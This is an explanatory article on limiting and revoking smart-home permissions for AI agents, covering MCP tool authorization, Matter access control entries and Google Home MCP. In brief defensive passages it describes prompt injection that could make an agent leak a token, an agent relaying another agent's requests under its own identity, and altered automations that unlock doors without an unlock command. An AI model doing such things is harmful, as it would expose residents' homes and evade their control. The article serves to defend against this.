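# Permissions and credentials for AI agents on a home network and its devices

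## The home network, its devices and what an agent is given

A smart home is a dwelling whose lights, heating, locks and cameras take commands over a network. Most of those commands have come from phone apps, voice assistants and fixed schedules. A newer source is the AI agent, a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out actions for a person. Before an agent can turn down the heating, it needs a credential, which is data such as a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking or what they may do. Often it also needs access to the home's private network. Residents have to decide how much access to grant, and they need a way to limit and revoke it. Shivam, in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, reported in September 2026 that Google had begun opening its home platform to outside agents, so an agent may come from neither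 the device's maker nor the platform's owner.

An ordinary home might have a router that connects it to the internet and a laptop that runs the agent. A hub, the device or software the resident uses to control other devices from one place, manages a front-door lock, a thermostat, an occupancy sensor and the lights. The laptop shares the local network with a camera and a network storage box that holds the family's backups and photographs. The resident wants the agent to turn the heating down when everyone is out and have the rooms warm again by evening.

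### Three routes to a thermostat

Many devices keep a connection open to their maker's servers and receive commands through it. If the agent sets such a thermostat to 18 °C, the command leaves the house, passes a check against the resident's account in the maker's cloud, and comes back to the thermostat. A voice assistant may add a second company to the route. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) describes how Amazon's Alexa cloud submits an instruction by calling the programming interface of the manufacturer's cloud. Contact with a cloud is common. In *Unveiling Behavioral Transparency of Protocols Communicated by IoT Networked Assets* (2024), all ten devices examined looked up the addresses of their cloud servers. The sample is small, though, and a lookup shows only that a device contacts its cloud, not that its commands arrive that way.

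A hub gives commands a shorter route to the thermostat. The agent sends the command to the hub, which relays it using a protocol the thermostat supports, such as Zigbee, Bluetooth mesh or the cross-brand standard Matter. A Zigbee sensor has no address on the home's Wi-Fi, so the laptop can reach it only through the hub. The hub therefore already has authority over every device paired with it, and an agent working through the hub gets some of that authority.

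In the remaining route, the laptop sends the command directly to the thermostat over the local network. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) calls this LAN control when a phone does it, and contrasts it with WAN control, where the phone and device are on different networks. *Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments* (Jimenez, 2026) describes how an agent could do the same. It is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, so it is only a proposal. In the draft, the agent sends each device it detects one request for a list of what the device offers and another for a description with units, permitted values and the room. The agent can then read a sensor or change a setting on a device it has never encountered.

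The route a command takes determines what can reject it. The maker's servers can reject a command sent through the cloud, and the hub can reject one sent through the hub. If the command goes directly to the thermostat, only the thermostat can reject it. A thermostat may well accept commands from both the hub and the maker's app, in which case a limit the resident sets in the hub has no effect on commands sent through the cloud.

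### What the router keeps apart

A typical home router blocks connections that start on the internet and allows those that start inside the home. The maker of a device on the cloud route therefore can't normally connect to it from outside, so the device connects to the maker's servers and keeps that connection open.

The same router usually blocks nothing between two devices inside the home. For *In the Room Where It Happens*, Girish, Hu and colleagues recorded the traffic of 93 devices in late 2022, in a lab furnished like a studio apartment. They found that 43 of the devices contacted at least one other directly. A scan from inside the lab found open ports (numbered points at which a program waits for connections) on 61 devices, with 178 distinct port numbers for one of the two main transport protocols and 115 for the other. These counts come from a single lab and are almost four years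 old, and current products may well have fewer open ports. But devices can reach one another because the network allows it, and buying newer devices does not change that. A household can separate devices with a guest network or some other partition if the router offers one.

Devices also make themselves easy to find, so that residents don't have to type in addresses by hand. *A Survey on Application Layer Protocols for IoT Networks* (2024) explains the two usual methods. With multicast DNS (mDNS), a program sends the whole network a query for the machine that has a given name or offers a given service, and every machine that receives the exchange can record the result. With the Simple Service Discovery Protocol (SSDP), a program multicasts a request, and any device with a matching service replies only to that program. *An Overview of UPnP-based IoT Security* (2020) describes devices that,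 after joining a network, also advertise their services at regular intervals without waiting for a request. In the lab that Girish and colleagues studied, 44% of devices used mDNS and 32% used SSDP. Some of the visible names had been chosen by owners and mentioned a room or a person. An agent on the laptop can therefore learn that the home has a camera without being told.

An agent that can find a device on a home network can sometimes control it with no credential beyond access to the Wi-Fi. According to *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025), designers commonly treat the local network as trusted, and several studies report devices that relax their checks for requests from within it. Girish and colleagues cite a TP-Link protocol that lets other machines on the network control TP-Link devices without authentication.

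### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who or what sent a request, and authorization determines whether that sender may do what it requests. The hub can verify that a request came from the agent on the laptop and still refuse to unlock the front door, and it should refuse if the resident never allowed the agent to unlock it. A hub can also authorize a request without establishing who sent it, because many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

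The quickest way for a resident to give an agent authority is to share her own hub password with it. The hub then cannot distinguish the agent from her, so the agent can do everything she can, the log records its actions as hers, and she has to change her password to stop it.

Delegation means giving another party authority to act for you while it remains identifiable as that party. Here the agent gets its own credential, which can allow less than the resident's does and which she can cancel without affecting her own login. Devices still lack some of the mechanisms for this. Jimenez's draft, which builds on the lightweight web-like protocol CoAP, leaves to future work a standard way for CoAP devices to distinguish an autonomous agent from an app operated by a person. Without this, a device cannot apply stricter rules to agents than to people unless the agent has a separate credential.

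### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Much of the current work on connecting agents to homes uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol by which an agent discovers and calls tools that a server offers. Model Context Protocol's description of the architecture has three parts. The host is the agent program on the laptop, which runs the conversation and holds its full history. Inside the host are clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server offers a set of tools, and it can be another process on the laptop or a service somewhere else. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange between them, which for the heating would go like this:

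1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a name, a description and a schema for each, the schema being a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects.
2. The host gives the model those descriptions along with the resident's request.
3. The model picks a tool and writes out its inputs: set the thermostat, 18 °C.
4. The client sends that call to the server, with a credential if the server demands one.
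5. The server checks the call and either carries it out, in this case by instructing the hub, or returns an error.
6. The client passes the result back to the model, which may finish or call another tool.

The model only produces text. Ordinary programs do everything that touches the thermostat, and any of them could include a check. The server can leave a tool such as "unlock" off the list in step 1 if the caller's credential does not cover it, so the model never receives its description. The server can also state a temperature range in the schema, but a schema only describes what the server expects. A model can still write a value outside that range, such as 30 °C, so the specification requires servers to validate every input and control access. It recommends human oversight but does not require it. There "should" be a human able to deny a call, and applications "should" ask for confirmation,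 but a program can comply with the protocol without providing either.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Where a server supports it over the web, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) distinguishes error 401, which means the token is missing, invalid or expired, from error 403, which means the token is valid but does not cover the request. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a post from the vendor Permit.io, argues that general permission to call tools does not settle whether this caller may use this tool with these inputs at this moment. Permit.io has a commercial interest in the distinction, but it does apply to the thermostat, since a token that lets an agent set the temperature does not settle whether the agent may set it to 30 °C.

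The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026) also removed the opening handshake and the session that linked successive calls. Each request is now independent and must include a token if the server requires one. A server can therefore decide whether to allow each call separately, rather than rely on a decision it made at the start of the conversation.

### Where the credential sits

The model is not involved in presenting the credential in step 4. If the server is remote, the client adds the token to a header on every request. If the server is a local process, it takes its credentials from the environment under Model Context Protocol, which in practice means settings it reads on the laptop. Either way, the model can request 18 °C without the token ever appearing in its context, the text it works from.

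A token can easily end up in the model's context, either because a resident pastes it into the chat or because the agent program lets the model open configuration files that contain it. The model can then copy the token into a message or another tool's inputs, whether by mistake or through prompt injection, where the model follows text in something it reads as if the user had written it. Following MCP's own guidance can also put a credential in the context. A server that needs to remember something between calls gives the model an identifier to send back with the next call. If the server does not authenticate its callers, that identifier is itself a bearer token. Model Context Protocol acknowledges this and advises making the identifier hard to guess and limiting its lifetime.

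*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that in a typical deployment, hosts, clients and servers may all stand between the user and the system that does the work. In the example home, the MCP server has to authenticate to the hub, and it may not do so with the token the client sent, because the Model Context Protocol forbids servers to pass tokens on or to accept tokens that were not meant for them. The server therefore keeps a second credential, its own, for the hub. If that credential is the resident's full login, only the server's code keeps the agent within the limits of its token, however narrow those limits are.

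### The example grant

The resident wants to let the agent do only three things for 30 days: read the occupancy sensor, read whether the front door is locked, and set the thermostat anywhere from 16 to 21 °C. This is the example grant, and it has five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the grant allows | A request outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Occupancy sensor, lock, thermostat | View the camera |
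| Action | Read the sensor and the lock; set the thermostat | Unlock the door |
| Parameter range | 16 to 21 °C | Set 22 °C |
| Duration | 30 days from approval | Any request on day 31 |
| Onward delegation | None | Pass the authority to a second agent |

A permission that covers whole devices would work for the first row but not the second, where the agent may only read the lock's state. The third row is also difficult, because the thermostat's limits are wider than the resident's. The sample thermostat in the draft by Jimenez is described as accepting 0 to 35 °C. One of the draft's examples has the agent set a bedroom to 22 °C, which is a sensible temperature but one degree outside what this resident allowed. A device can enforce limits that keep people and pipes safe, but it can't enforce a particular resident's limits unless the credential or some other record supplies them.

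After changing a setting, Jimenez's tool reads the device again and reports the old value, the requested value and the new one. This is a useful guard against a model wrongly treating a failed change as successful. Read literally, the example grant does not permit reading the thermostat. The reasonable interpretation is that it permits this check, because confirming a change is part of making it, but not a separate query about the past month's heating history.

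It may be hard to learn before buying a product whether it supports such a grant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 117 academic papers on protecting privacy in smart homes with the public documentation of 86 devices. They found none of the papers' more inventive access-control schemes in the documentation. They counted only what manufacturers publish, so some devices may have features their makers don't mention.

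The grant also covers only what the agent may request from the hub and its devices. The laptop running the agent is still on the same network as the camera and the storage box, and it may have saved passwords for both. Even if the hub enforced every row of the table, it would not stop the laptop from connecting directly to the camera.

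## How Matter devices decide who may control them

Matter, a standard from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, lets devices reject commands themselves, even those the laptop sends directly. Each device keeps a list of who may do what on it and checks every request against the list. If the agent has its own identity, a limit in the thermostat's list still applies when the agent bypasses the hub.

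The list depends on how Matter divides up a device, which Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Data Model and device types* describes. A device contains one or more nodes, each with its own network address. Matter groups a node's functions into clusters, which hold attributes (values a controller can read and sometimes write), commands and events. The thermostat cluster, for example, has an attribute for the heating setpoint, the temperature the thermostat tries to maintain. Nodes also have numbered endpoints for separate functions, such as the two sockets of a double plug.

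### Joining a fabric

To set up a new thermostat, the resident scans its setup code with the hub's app. The hub uses the passcode in that code to open a temporary session with the thermostat. The program doing the setup is called the commissioner. According to the Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide*, which documents shared code that makers can build on, the commissioner has Administer, Matter's highest privilege, throughout this session. It uses this privilege to install a certificate on the thermostat.

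The certificate makes the thermostat a member of a fabric, a group of devices and controllers that trust the same root certificate. Each member's certificate contains a node ID, the number that identifies that member within the fabric. From then on, the hub and the thermostat open sessions by exchanging certificates and proving that they hold the matching private keys. Unlike a bearer token, a copied certificate is useless without its private key. Malware on the agent's laptop could still steal that key or use it on the laptop.

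The command that installs the certificate also writes the first entry in the thermostat's access control list. In the guide's example the entry reads:

- Privilege: Administer
- AuthMode: CASE
- Subjects: 112233
- Targets: (all)

CASE is the certificate-based session, and 112233 is the commissioner's node ID. The device automatically adds this entry, which lets the commissioner perform every operation on it, so if the agent's software commissions the thermostat, the agent becomes its administrator. Least privilege, the rule that a party should hold only the authority its task needs, therefore depends partly on who sets up the device. The hub should commission the thermostat, and the agent should join the fabric afterwards as an ordinary member.

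### What an entry contains

The formal definition from the Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021) gives an entry four fields.

- **Privilege** is the level of access: View, Operate, Manage or Administer.
- **AuthMode** is the kind of session the entry applies to. It is either CASE or Group, which covers messages that a controller sends to several devices at once.
- **Subjects** lists the node IDs or group IDs that get the privilege.
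- **Targets** lists the parts of the device the entry covers. A target can name a cluster, an endpoint or both. The standard also allows a device type as a target, but the SDK does not support this yet.

If an entry's Subjects field is empty, the entry applies to anyone on the fabric who uses the kind of session it specifies. If its Targets field is empty, it covers the whole device. An Operate entry with both fields empty therefore opens the device's main functions to every controller on the fabric.

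A subject can also be a tag that several controllers have in their certificates, which saves listing each one. The guide shows an Administer entry with such a tag, which makes every controller with the tag an administrator. A household that uses such an entry has to keep the tag out of the agent's certificate. Otherwise the agent becomes an administrator of every device with that entry, without anyone editing a list.

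Each privilege includes those below it. By default, reading an attribute or event requires View, and writing an attribute or sending a command requires Operate, but a cluster can require a higher privilege. The thermostat's requirements below come from revision 7 of the cluster definition by the Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021).

| Privilege | What it adds | On the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
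| View | Reading | Read the temperature, the setpoint and, on some models, occupancy |
| Operate | The device's main function | Change the setpoint, choose a preset |
| Manage | Lasting configuration | Turn the heating off, change the setpoint limits, edit presets |
| Administer | The access control list | Give another node access |

A preset is a saved setting, such as "away", with its own temperatures. Matter 1.5.1 uses revision 10 of the thermostat cluster, so some requirements for a current product may differ.

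Suppose that the agent now asks for 18 °C:

1. The agent's controller, a program on the laptop, opens a CASE session. The thermostat learns the controller's node ID and fabric from its certificate.
2. The controller asks to write 18 °C to the heating setpoint.
3. The thermostat looks up the privilege this needs, which is Operate.
4. It searches the fabric's entries for one that matches the session, the node ID and the cluster, and that grants Operate or higher.
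5. If it finds one, it goes on to check the value. If not, it returns an "access denied" error.

This check does not depend on why the model requested 18 °C, so a request based on a misreading of the resident's calendar passes as easily as a sensible one.

Access control entries can only grant authority. Matter.js, an open-source implementation whose code reproduces the specification's text, describes each entry as a single grant of privilege. An administrator can't add an entry that excludes a particular node. To take authority away, she has to change or delete every entry that grants it.

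### The example grant as three entries

Each device holds its own list, so the example grant needs a separate entry on the thermostat, the occupancy sensor and the lock. The example assumes that all three are Matter devices and that the hub, as administrator, has given the agent's controller a certificate with node ID 7001.

| Device | Privilege | AuthMode | Subjects | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
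| Thermostat | Operate | CASE | 7001 | Thermostat cluster |
| Occupancy sensor | View | CASE | 7001 | Occupancy Sensing cluster |
| Front-door lock | View | CASE | 7001 | Door Lock cluster |

With these entries, the agent can set the heating and read the sensor and the lock. It can't unlock the door, because a command needs at least Operate and the agent has only View on the lock. It can't view a Matter camera, because the camera has no entry for node 7001. If the camera also accepts connections outside Matter, this list doesn't block them.

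The entries still allow more than the resident meant to grant. The View privilege on the lock lets the agent read every attribute and event in the cluster that needs only View, though the resident meant to reveal only whether the door is locked. The Operate privilege on the thermostat lets the agent change the cooling setpoint as well as the heating one, if the thermostat has both. Operate also includes View, so the agent can check that a change worked, but it can also read the thermostat's data for other purposes.

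A Zigbee sensor needs more care because the hub can present it to the fabric as one of the hub's own endpoints. In that case, the access control entry belongs on the hub and should name that endpoint. An entry that names only the cluster would cover every occupancy sensor the hub presents.

Each device must support at least three access control entries per fabric according to the SDK's guide, or four according to the Alliance's formal definition, and the commissioner's own entry uses one of them. That leaves room for this agent, but a household with several agents that each need different limits could run out of entries on a device that supports only the minimum.

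### What the entries cannot express

The resident wants the agent to keep the setpoint between 16 and 21 °C. An access control entry can't hold a temperature, but the thermostat has its own limits. In revision 7, the default heating range is 7 to 30 °C, and anyone with the Manage privilege can narrow it if the maker included the optional setting for this. The specification text in Matter.js requires the thermostat to return an error when a setpoint falls outside the range. The resident could therefore set the limits to 16 and 21 °C, and the agent, with only the Operate privilege, could not change them.

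But these limits apply to everyone who uses the thermostat. If the resident wants 23 °C on a cold evening, she has to raise the maximum, which also lets the agent request 23 °C. The mechanism is better suited to an office where nobody should exceed 21 °C than to a home where only the agent should be held to that limit.

Keeping the agent at Operate also prevents it from recalibrating the thermostat's temperature reading, which a node with Manage could shift by up to 2.5 °C in revision 7. If the thermostat read 2.5 °C too low, it would heat the room to 23.5 °C even though the setpoint stayed at 21 °C.

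An entry has no expiry date either, so the hub has to delete all three entries after 30 days, or the agent keeps its access. An administrator could instead issue the agent a short-lived certificate, but a device can reject an expired certificate only if it has the current date. Deleting an entry takes effect immediately because the device checks each request against the current list. But a lock that is offline on day 30 will keep its old entry until the hub can reach it again.

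Deleting an entry with the SDK's tools is also slightly risky. The tools can't remove a single entry, so the administrator has to rewrite the entire list. According to the guide, a rewrite may take several messages, and each part takes effect as it arrives. An administrator that does not put its own entry first may lose access partway through.

Suppose the resident later asks the agent to lock the door at night. Under Matter's default, permission to lock the door also lets the agent unlock it. Pigweed's *Add DiagnosticLog and Update zap file*, a change to sample software for a lock, shows LockDoor and UnlockDoor as separate commands. But both belong to the Door Lock cluster, an entry can only grant access to the whole cluster, and Operate is enough for both commands by default.

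The standard could separate locking from unlocking by requiring a higher privilege for unlocking. In a similar example in the specification, an industrial fan requires the Manage privilege for a setting that an ordinary fan allows with Operate. The Alliance would have to make this change, since a resident can't change which privilege her own lock requires.

Matter only partly enforces the ban on onward delegation. Without the Administer privilege, the agent can't add a second agent to any access control list. But it can still pass along a second agent's requests as its own, and each will reach the thermostat as a request from node 7001. The thermostat's record of setpoint changes may not help to work out what happened, because it classes changes as manual, scheduled or external, and commands from the resident's phone and from the agent both count as external. Changes to the access control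 list are easier to trace, because the device records which administrator made them.

### Forbidding single commands

Matter 1.4 added access restrictions, which can be much more precise than access control entries. A restriction can forbid a fabric, including its administrators, from reading or writing an attribute, invoking a particular command or reading an event. If the agent had its own fabric, a restriction on UnlockDoor for that fabric would prevent the agent from unlocking the door but still allow it to lock the door. The resident's own fabric would keep both commands.

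The Alliance designed restrictions for a different purpose. The specification gives the example of a home router managed by an internet provider, which needs the customer's consent before another party can perform certain administrative functions. The owner or a service associated with the device's maker sets the restrictions from outside the fabric. A fabric administrator who wants one lifted must request a review. The device replies with a token and must report on the review within an hour, possibly with instructions or a web address where the owner can decide.

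This separation would be valuable for agents, because even an agent with Administer could not remove the restriction by itself. But the feature is optional, and the specification advises makers to use it sparingly because it may confuse controllers. The specification also limits where makers may apply restrictions, so a front-door lock is unlikely to have them.

### Several fabrics on one device

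A device can belong to several fabrics at once, a feature called multi-admin, which lets a household control the same thermostat from, say, Apple Home and Google Home. Each fabric has its own access control entries on the device, and the device shows them only to that fabric. A resident who checks the list through one platform may therefore not see what an agent can do through another.

Multi-admin is also the easiest way to give an agent too much authority. When the agent's software commissions the thermostat into its own fabric, it gets the automatic Administer entry. The resident may have meant to share one temperature setting, but the agent can now change the setpoint limits and give other nodes on its fabric access to the thermostat. The narrow entries for node 7001 avoid this, but they require the platform that runs the existing fabric to give the agent a certificate.

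Sharing devices one at a time is tedious, but it makes the resident think about each one. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes* introduced Enhanced Multi-Admin, in which a single consent can connect both existing and new devices to several platforms. This saves a lot of pairing, but a resident who consents when she owns only a thermostat may also be sharing a lock she buys later.

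### One fabric with several administrators

Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, extends sharing with Joint Fabric. CableLabs' *What Is Joint Fabric?* (2026) describes two existing fabrics merging after one side accepts an invitation from the other. A shared datastore then holds the permissions and the list of controllers and devices. Both administrators can manage every device, including any that either adds later.

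This is hard to reconcile with least privilege. Suppose the resident's hub and her partner's platform merge their fabrics. The hub can limit the agent to its three entries, but the partner's platform can widen those entries, and an agent that acts through that platform as an administrator doesn't need them. Carelessness by either administrator can therefore leave the lock exposed.

CableLabs, which does research for cable operators, presents this broad access as an advantage. It gives the example of a technician who becomes a temporary co-administrator during a visit, with full access to the shared fabric. The technician might need access to only one faulty sensor, but full access also includes the front door. CableLabs also expects an operator's home gateway to get data from every Matter device, including each device's type and live operating information.

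Joint Fabric makes authority easier to withdraw. An administrator can separate the fabrics in a single action, and CableLabs gives the example of a tenant who moves out while the equipment stays. With traditional multi-admin, someone may have to remove the unwanted fabric from each device. The shared datastore could also show the household all its permissions in one place. These benefits are good reasons for two residents to share a fabric, but they give little reason to make an agent a co-administrator, because the example grant needs none of the authority that the Administer privilege adds.

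### Suggestions instead of commands

Matter 1.6 also adds Thermostat Suggestions, which leave the final decision to the thermostat. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*, a controller suggests one of the thermostat's presets for a limited time. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the user's preferences and current conditions. If it doesn't follow the suggestion, it returns a standardized explanation.

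In the example home, the resident could create an "away" preset at 16 °C and a "home" preset at 20 °C, both within her range. The agent would suggest one or the other. If she had just turned the dial up by hand, the thermostat could ignore an "away" suggestion that arrived moments later, because she probably didn't want it. If the agent had sent an ordinary command instead, the thermostat might have turned the heating down.

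A suggestion carries less authority than a command, which suits an agent that sometimes misjudges whether anyone is home. The thermostat can detect when a suggestion conflicts with information it has, such as a recent manual change or an agreement with the electricity company to reduce demand at certain hours. But if the agent suggests "away" while someone is asleep upstairs and the thermostat has no sign of it, the suggestion may well go through. The time limit applies to each suggestion separately, so the agent still has permission to make more after one expires.

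A further difficulty is that the thermostat's access control list may be unable to limit an agent to making suggestions. By default, sending any command to the thermostat requires Operate, and Operate on the thermostat cluster also lets the agent write the setpoint directly. Unless suggestions require only View, any agent permitted to make them is also permitted to change the setpoint. Software between the agent and the thermostat could still enforce the limit by giving the model a tool for suggestions but none for setpoints.

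### What residents can use now

The Matter Handbook lists 1.6 as the latest release. The standard normally has two main releases a year, and the last two autumn releases came out in November, so another may follow soon.

Products lag behind the Matter specification. In July 2026, Homey was still one of the few smart-home platforms certified for Matter 1.5 (Wilmot, 2026, *Homey just became one of the few smart home platforms certified for Matter 1.5*). In June, Apple Home did not yet support every feature of Matter 1.4 (MacRumors, 2026, *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats*). Joint Fabric is also optional, and two fabrics can merge only if both support it. Most households will probably not have Joint Fabric or Thermostat Suggestions for some time.

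Access control lists are much older than these features, but a resident may have no convenient way to edit them. The SDK's guide shows how to edit them with a command-line program and an interactive programming tool. The user must know node IDs for both, and must also enter clusters and privileges as numbers in the command-line program. The Alliance's announcements of Matter 1.4 and 1.6 describe easier sharing between platforms but don't mention a screen where a resident could write an entry such as the one for node 7001. A platform could build that screen on top of the existing standard. Until her platform does, the resident depends on it to write narrow entries for her, and it may instead give the agent access through the platform's own administrator identity. The thermostat then can't distinguish the agent from the platform, so it applies the platform's privileges to the agent's requests.

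## How Google Home, SmartThings, Alexa and Apple Home grant access

If an agent works through a smart-home platform's administrator identity, any limit that applies only to the agent has to come from the platform. Google Home, Samsung's SmartThings, Amazon's Alexa and Apple Home have permission systems designed mainly for phone apps, device makers and family members. Google added access for outside agents in September 2026, and its older rules for apps help explain how far a resident can restrict that access.

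### Google's consent screen for apps

Suppose the hub in the example home runs Google Home. To let another company's app control her devices, the resident opens the app and signs in with her Google Account, which brings up a consent screen. According to Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*, she first picks a home if she has more than one. Tapping Allow then gives the app every device of the types its developer registered for, unless she first opens a list and switches off whole types. For types that Google considers sensitive, such as locks, she can also allow or refuse individual devices.

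A verified app can use this screen to request only the device types Google has already approved for it, according to Google's *Permissions API* documentation for Android developers. An app approved only for thermostats and occupancy sensors can't request the camera, even if the resident would have agreed.

The permission also covers devices the resident adds later. If she leaves a device type switched on, Google links the app to every new device of that type. Sensitive types work the same way unless she has refused access to at least one device of that type, in which case she must approve each new one. The example home has only one lock, so if she allows the app to use it, she has refused none, and the app will automatically get access to a lock she later fits to the back door. A neighbor who has two locks and allowed only one would have to approve a third.

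Each switch is either on or off, with no separate setting for reading, so the resident can't let an app check the front door while forbidding it to send the lock any command. Google has another safeguard for the riskiest commands. Its developer policies, which predate Google's opening to outside agents, require device makers that connect through the cloud to verify the user a second time before an operation that makes a device less secure, such as unlocking a door or turning off a camera. The second check can be a PIN or a confirmation on a secured phone. Once the user has set it up, the maker may let her opt out.

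### Selected devices or the whole home

The consent screen uses OAuth, a protocol that lets a user authorize a program without giving it their password. The program receives a token with a scope, which is the set of resources and actions the token covers. Google's *HomePlatformOAuthScope* lists two scopes. The default scope lets an app "see, manage, and control selected devices". The wider scope lets the user grant access to the whole home and adds features such as linking a device maker's cloud to Google's.

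Developers choose the scope when they configure an app, and Google's *Account authorization on Android* lists this among the things to check before running its sample app. If a developer later moves from the default scope to the wider one, existing users have to consent again, so the developer can't extend an old permission to the whole home without asking them. But the default scope is still too broad for the example grant because, although it can leave out the camera, it combines permission to see a device with permission to control it.

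Linked apps can also create automations, which are rules such as "at 10 pm, turn off the lights". An automation can include a free-form command to Google's assistant, such as "play some music". The assistant can operate any device in the home, so without further checks, an app with access to only the thermostat could use a command to start the oven. Google prevents this in two ways. When an app creates an automation with a free-form command, both the app and the user must have access to all the user's devices except cameras. When the automation runs, both must have access to every device it acts on.

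### Who can remove an app

Google Home distinguishes administrators (called managers on some help pages) from members, whose access to settings and activity an administrator can restrict. These roles apply to people with Google Accounts, and Google has no separate role for agents. The roles may still limit an agent indirectly, because the automation rules require both the app and the user to have access. This suggests that an app linked by a member can't do more than that member can.

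A manager can view, change or remove any app linked to the home, including those another manager linked. In the Google Home app, she can unlink an app entirely, stop one person from using it, or unlink a single controller, such as a lost phone.

She can also remove an app from her Google Account page. This revokes her own token, which cuts the app off on all her phones and in all her homes, but other people in the household keep their connections. If her partner linked the same app, the app can still set the thermostat until someone removes that connection in the Google Home app. Google describes no expiry date for these permissions, so the resident has to remember to remove the app herself on day 31 of the example grant.

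### What Home MCP lets an agent do

On September 16, 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, a server that offers Google Home's functions as MCP tools. Any agent that supports the protocol can connect. *Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google names Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and Antigravity as examples. Early access was in English, for United States subscribers to a plan that costs $20 a month.

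According to the newsletter AI Central, a connected agent can list the rooms and devices, read their current state, control them, and analyze the log of past events. The log is probably the most revealing. Google's examples include a parent who asks what the children did when they got home and receives the camera clips. Another is counting the household's loads of laundry in a week. The resident in the example home wants her agent to know whether anyone is in right now, and one sensor reading is enough for that. An agent with months of history could also work out when the house is usually empty.

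Agents can also play a spoken message through a Google speaker and generate a dashboard that replaces the Google Home app's screen.

To set this up, the resident has to take on the work of a developer. Constantin lists the steps:

1. Create a project in Google Cloud, Google's service for developers, and enable the Home API.
2. Configure an OAuth consent screen.
3. Obtain a client ID and a client secret, by which the project identifies itself to Google.
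4. Enter the redirect address that the agent uses.
5. Publish the app.

Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. This would save the resident an hour of awkward setup, but the client secret could end up in the model's context, and the agent would be setting up its own access. The agent could instead explain each step while the resident enters the secret in the agent program's settings herself.

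Because the project is hers, Google's developer policies may apply to her too. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reports that Taylor Lehman, a product manager for Google Home, advises users to read those policies before connecting an agent. They cover the Home APIs and any that Google adds later, so they may well cover Home MCP. Some of the rules fit a household with an agent poorly. Developers may keep data for at most 10 days, but an agent program may keep its conversations, including occupancy readings, for much longer. The policies prohibit using the data to train AI models, which could be a problem if the agent's provider trains on conversations. They also prohibit software that changes settings mainly to save energy, unless Google approves it. Google probably wrote that rule for programs run by electricity companies, but turning the heating down in an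 empty house comes close to what it prohibits.

### The actions Google blocks

Outside agents can't unlock doors through Home MCP, and according to AI Central, this applies whatever else the user has permitted. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* adds that these agents can't open garage doors or disarm security alarms either.

This block is stronger than the second verification that Google requires from device makers. A PIN can leak into an agent's context, and a resident in a hurry may approve a phone prompt without reading it. With the block, nothing the agent could supply would make Google unlock the door. If Google lets agents lock doors, the block also separates locking from unlocking, which Matter's default privileges don't do. But Google can enforce it only on requests that pass through its servers, so it doesn't cover commands sent through the lock maker's cloud.

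AI Central reports that a household manager must separately authorize access to familiar faces, the names that Nest cameras attach to people they recognize, and that at least one compatible camera must already have facial recognition switched on. Separating this sensitive information from ordinary information is useful but limited, because an agent that receives a clip without names may still be able to describe the people in it and say when they came home.

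Google's setup guide warns that connecting an agent to Home MCP can cause "unexpected or even undesired" behavior, depending on the agent. The risk varies by agent because Google runs the server but someone else supplies the model. Google can refuse every unlock command, but it can't tell whether the resident wanted the heating off at noon.

### Whether a resident can limit the agent to some devices

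Constantin reported that a connected agent can access every device and its event history. Google's permission documents don't make clear whether a resident can limit this access. Neither the help page on third-party apps nor the Permissions API documentation mentions Home MCP.

A rule in the Permissions API documentation would explain the press account. Google treats an app as unverified if its developer hasn't registered it in the Google Home Developer Console. Such an app is meant for testing, so only users the developer has listed as testers, up to 100, can authorize it, and it gets access to all the devices in the chosen home. Constantin's account of the Home MCP setup doesn't mention registration in that console or Google's approval of particular device types. If Home MCP follows the same rule as apps, the resident's private project gets access to every device in the home, while a commercial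 app that Google has reviewed would let her choose what to share.

She can check this after connecting the agent. Managers normally change which device types an app can access on the Linked apps page in the Google Home app. If her project appears there with switches, she can turn off the camera and then have the agent call the tool that lists devices. She should read the tool's output itself, since the model's summary could be wrong.

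If there are no switches, she could try creating a second home in Google Home that contains only the thermostat, the sensor and the lock. Google's consent for apps applies to the home the user selects, so Home MCP may let her select that one. This would be clumsy, because the family would have to switch between two homes to control their devices. Until she has seen one of these methods work, the safe assumption is that the agent can reach the camera.

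### The November update

When Home MCP launched, agents could not create automations. Google has since extended it in an update that TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) dates to November 11. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), which gives the release notes in German, reports that agents can now create automations and view and update existing ones, including those residents made in the Google Home app. Agents can disable an automation but can't permanently delete one.

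The update also added device functions, including reading and controlling thermostats. Constantin had already named thermostats in September, so Google may have expanded partial support. Either way, an agent that connected for one purpose in September may have been able to do considerably more by mid-November. The release notes don't mention any new consent for the added functions.

Automations complicate the example grant because they keep working when the agent isn't running. If the resident asks for a warm house by evening, the agent might set the thermostat once, or it might create a rule that turns up the heating at 5 pm every day. She could easily forget such a rule. For ordinary linked apps, Google warns that automations may stop running as expected after a user removes the app's access. A resident who disconnects a Home MCP agent should check the automation list, including for rules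 of her own that the agent changed or disabled.

Security-sensitive actions remain blocked, but it is less clear how the block applies to automations that already contain such an action. If a household has a rule that unlocks the door when someone arrives, an agent that changed the rule's trigger could unlock the door at the wrong time without sending an unlock command. A cautious household would remove such rules before connecting an agent.

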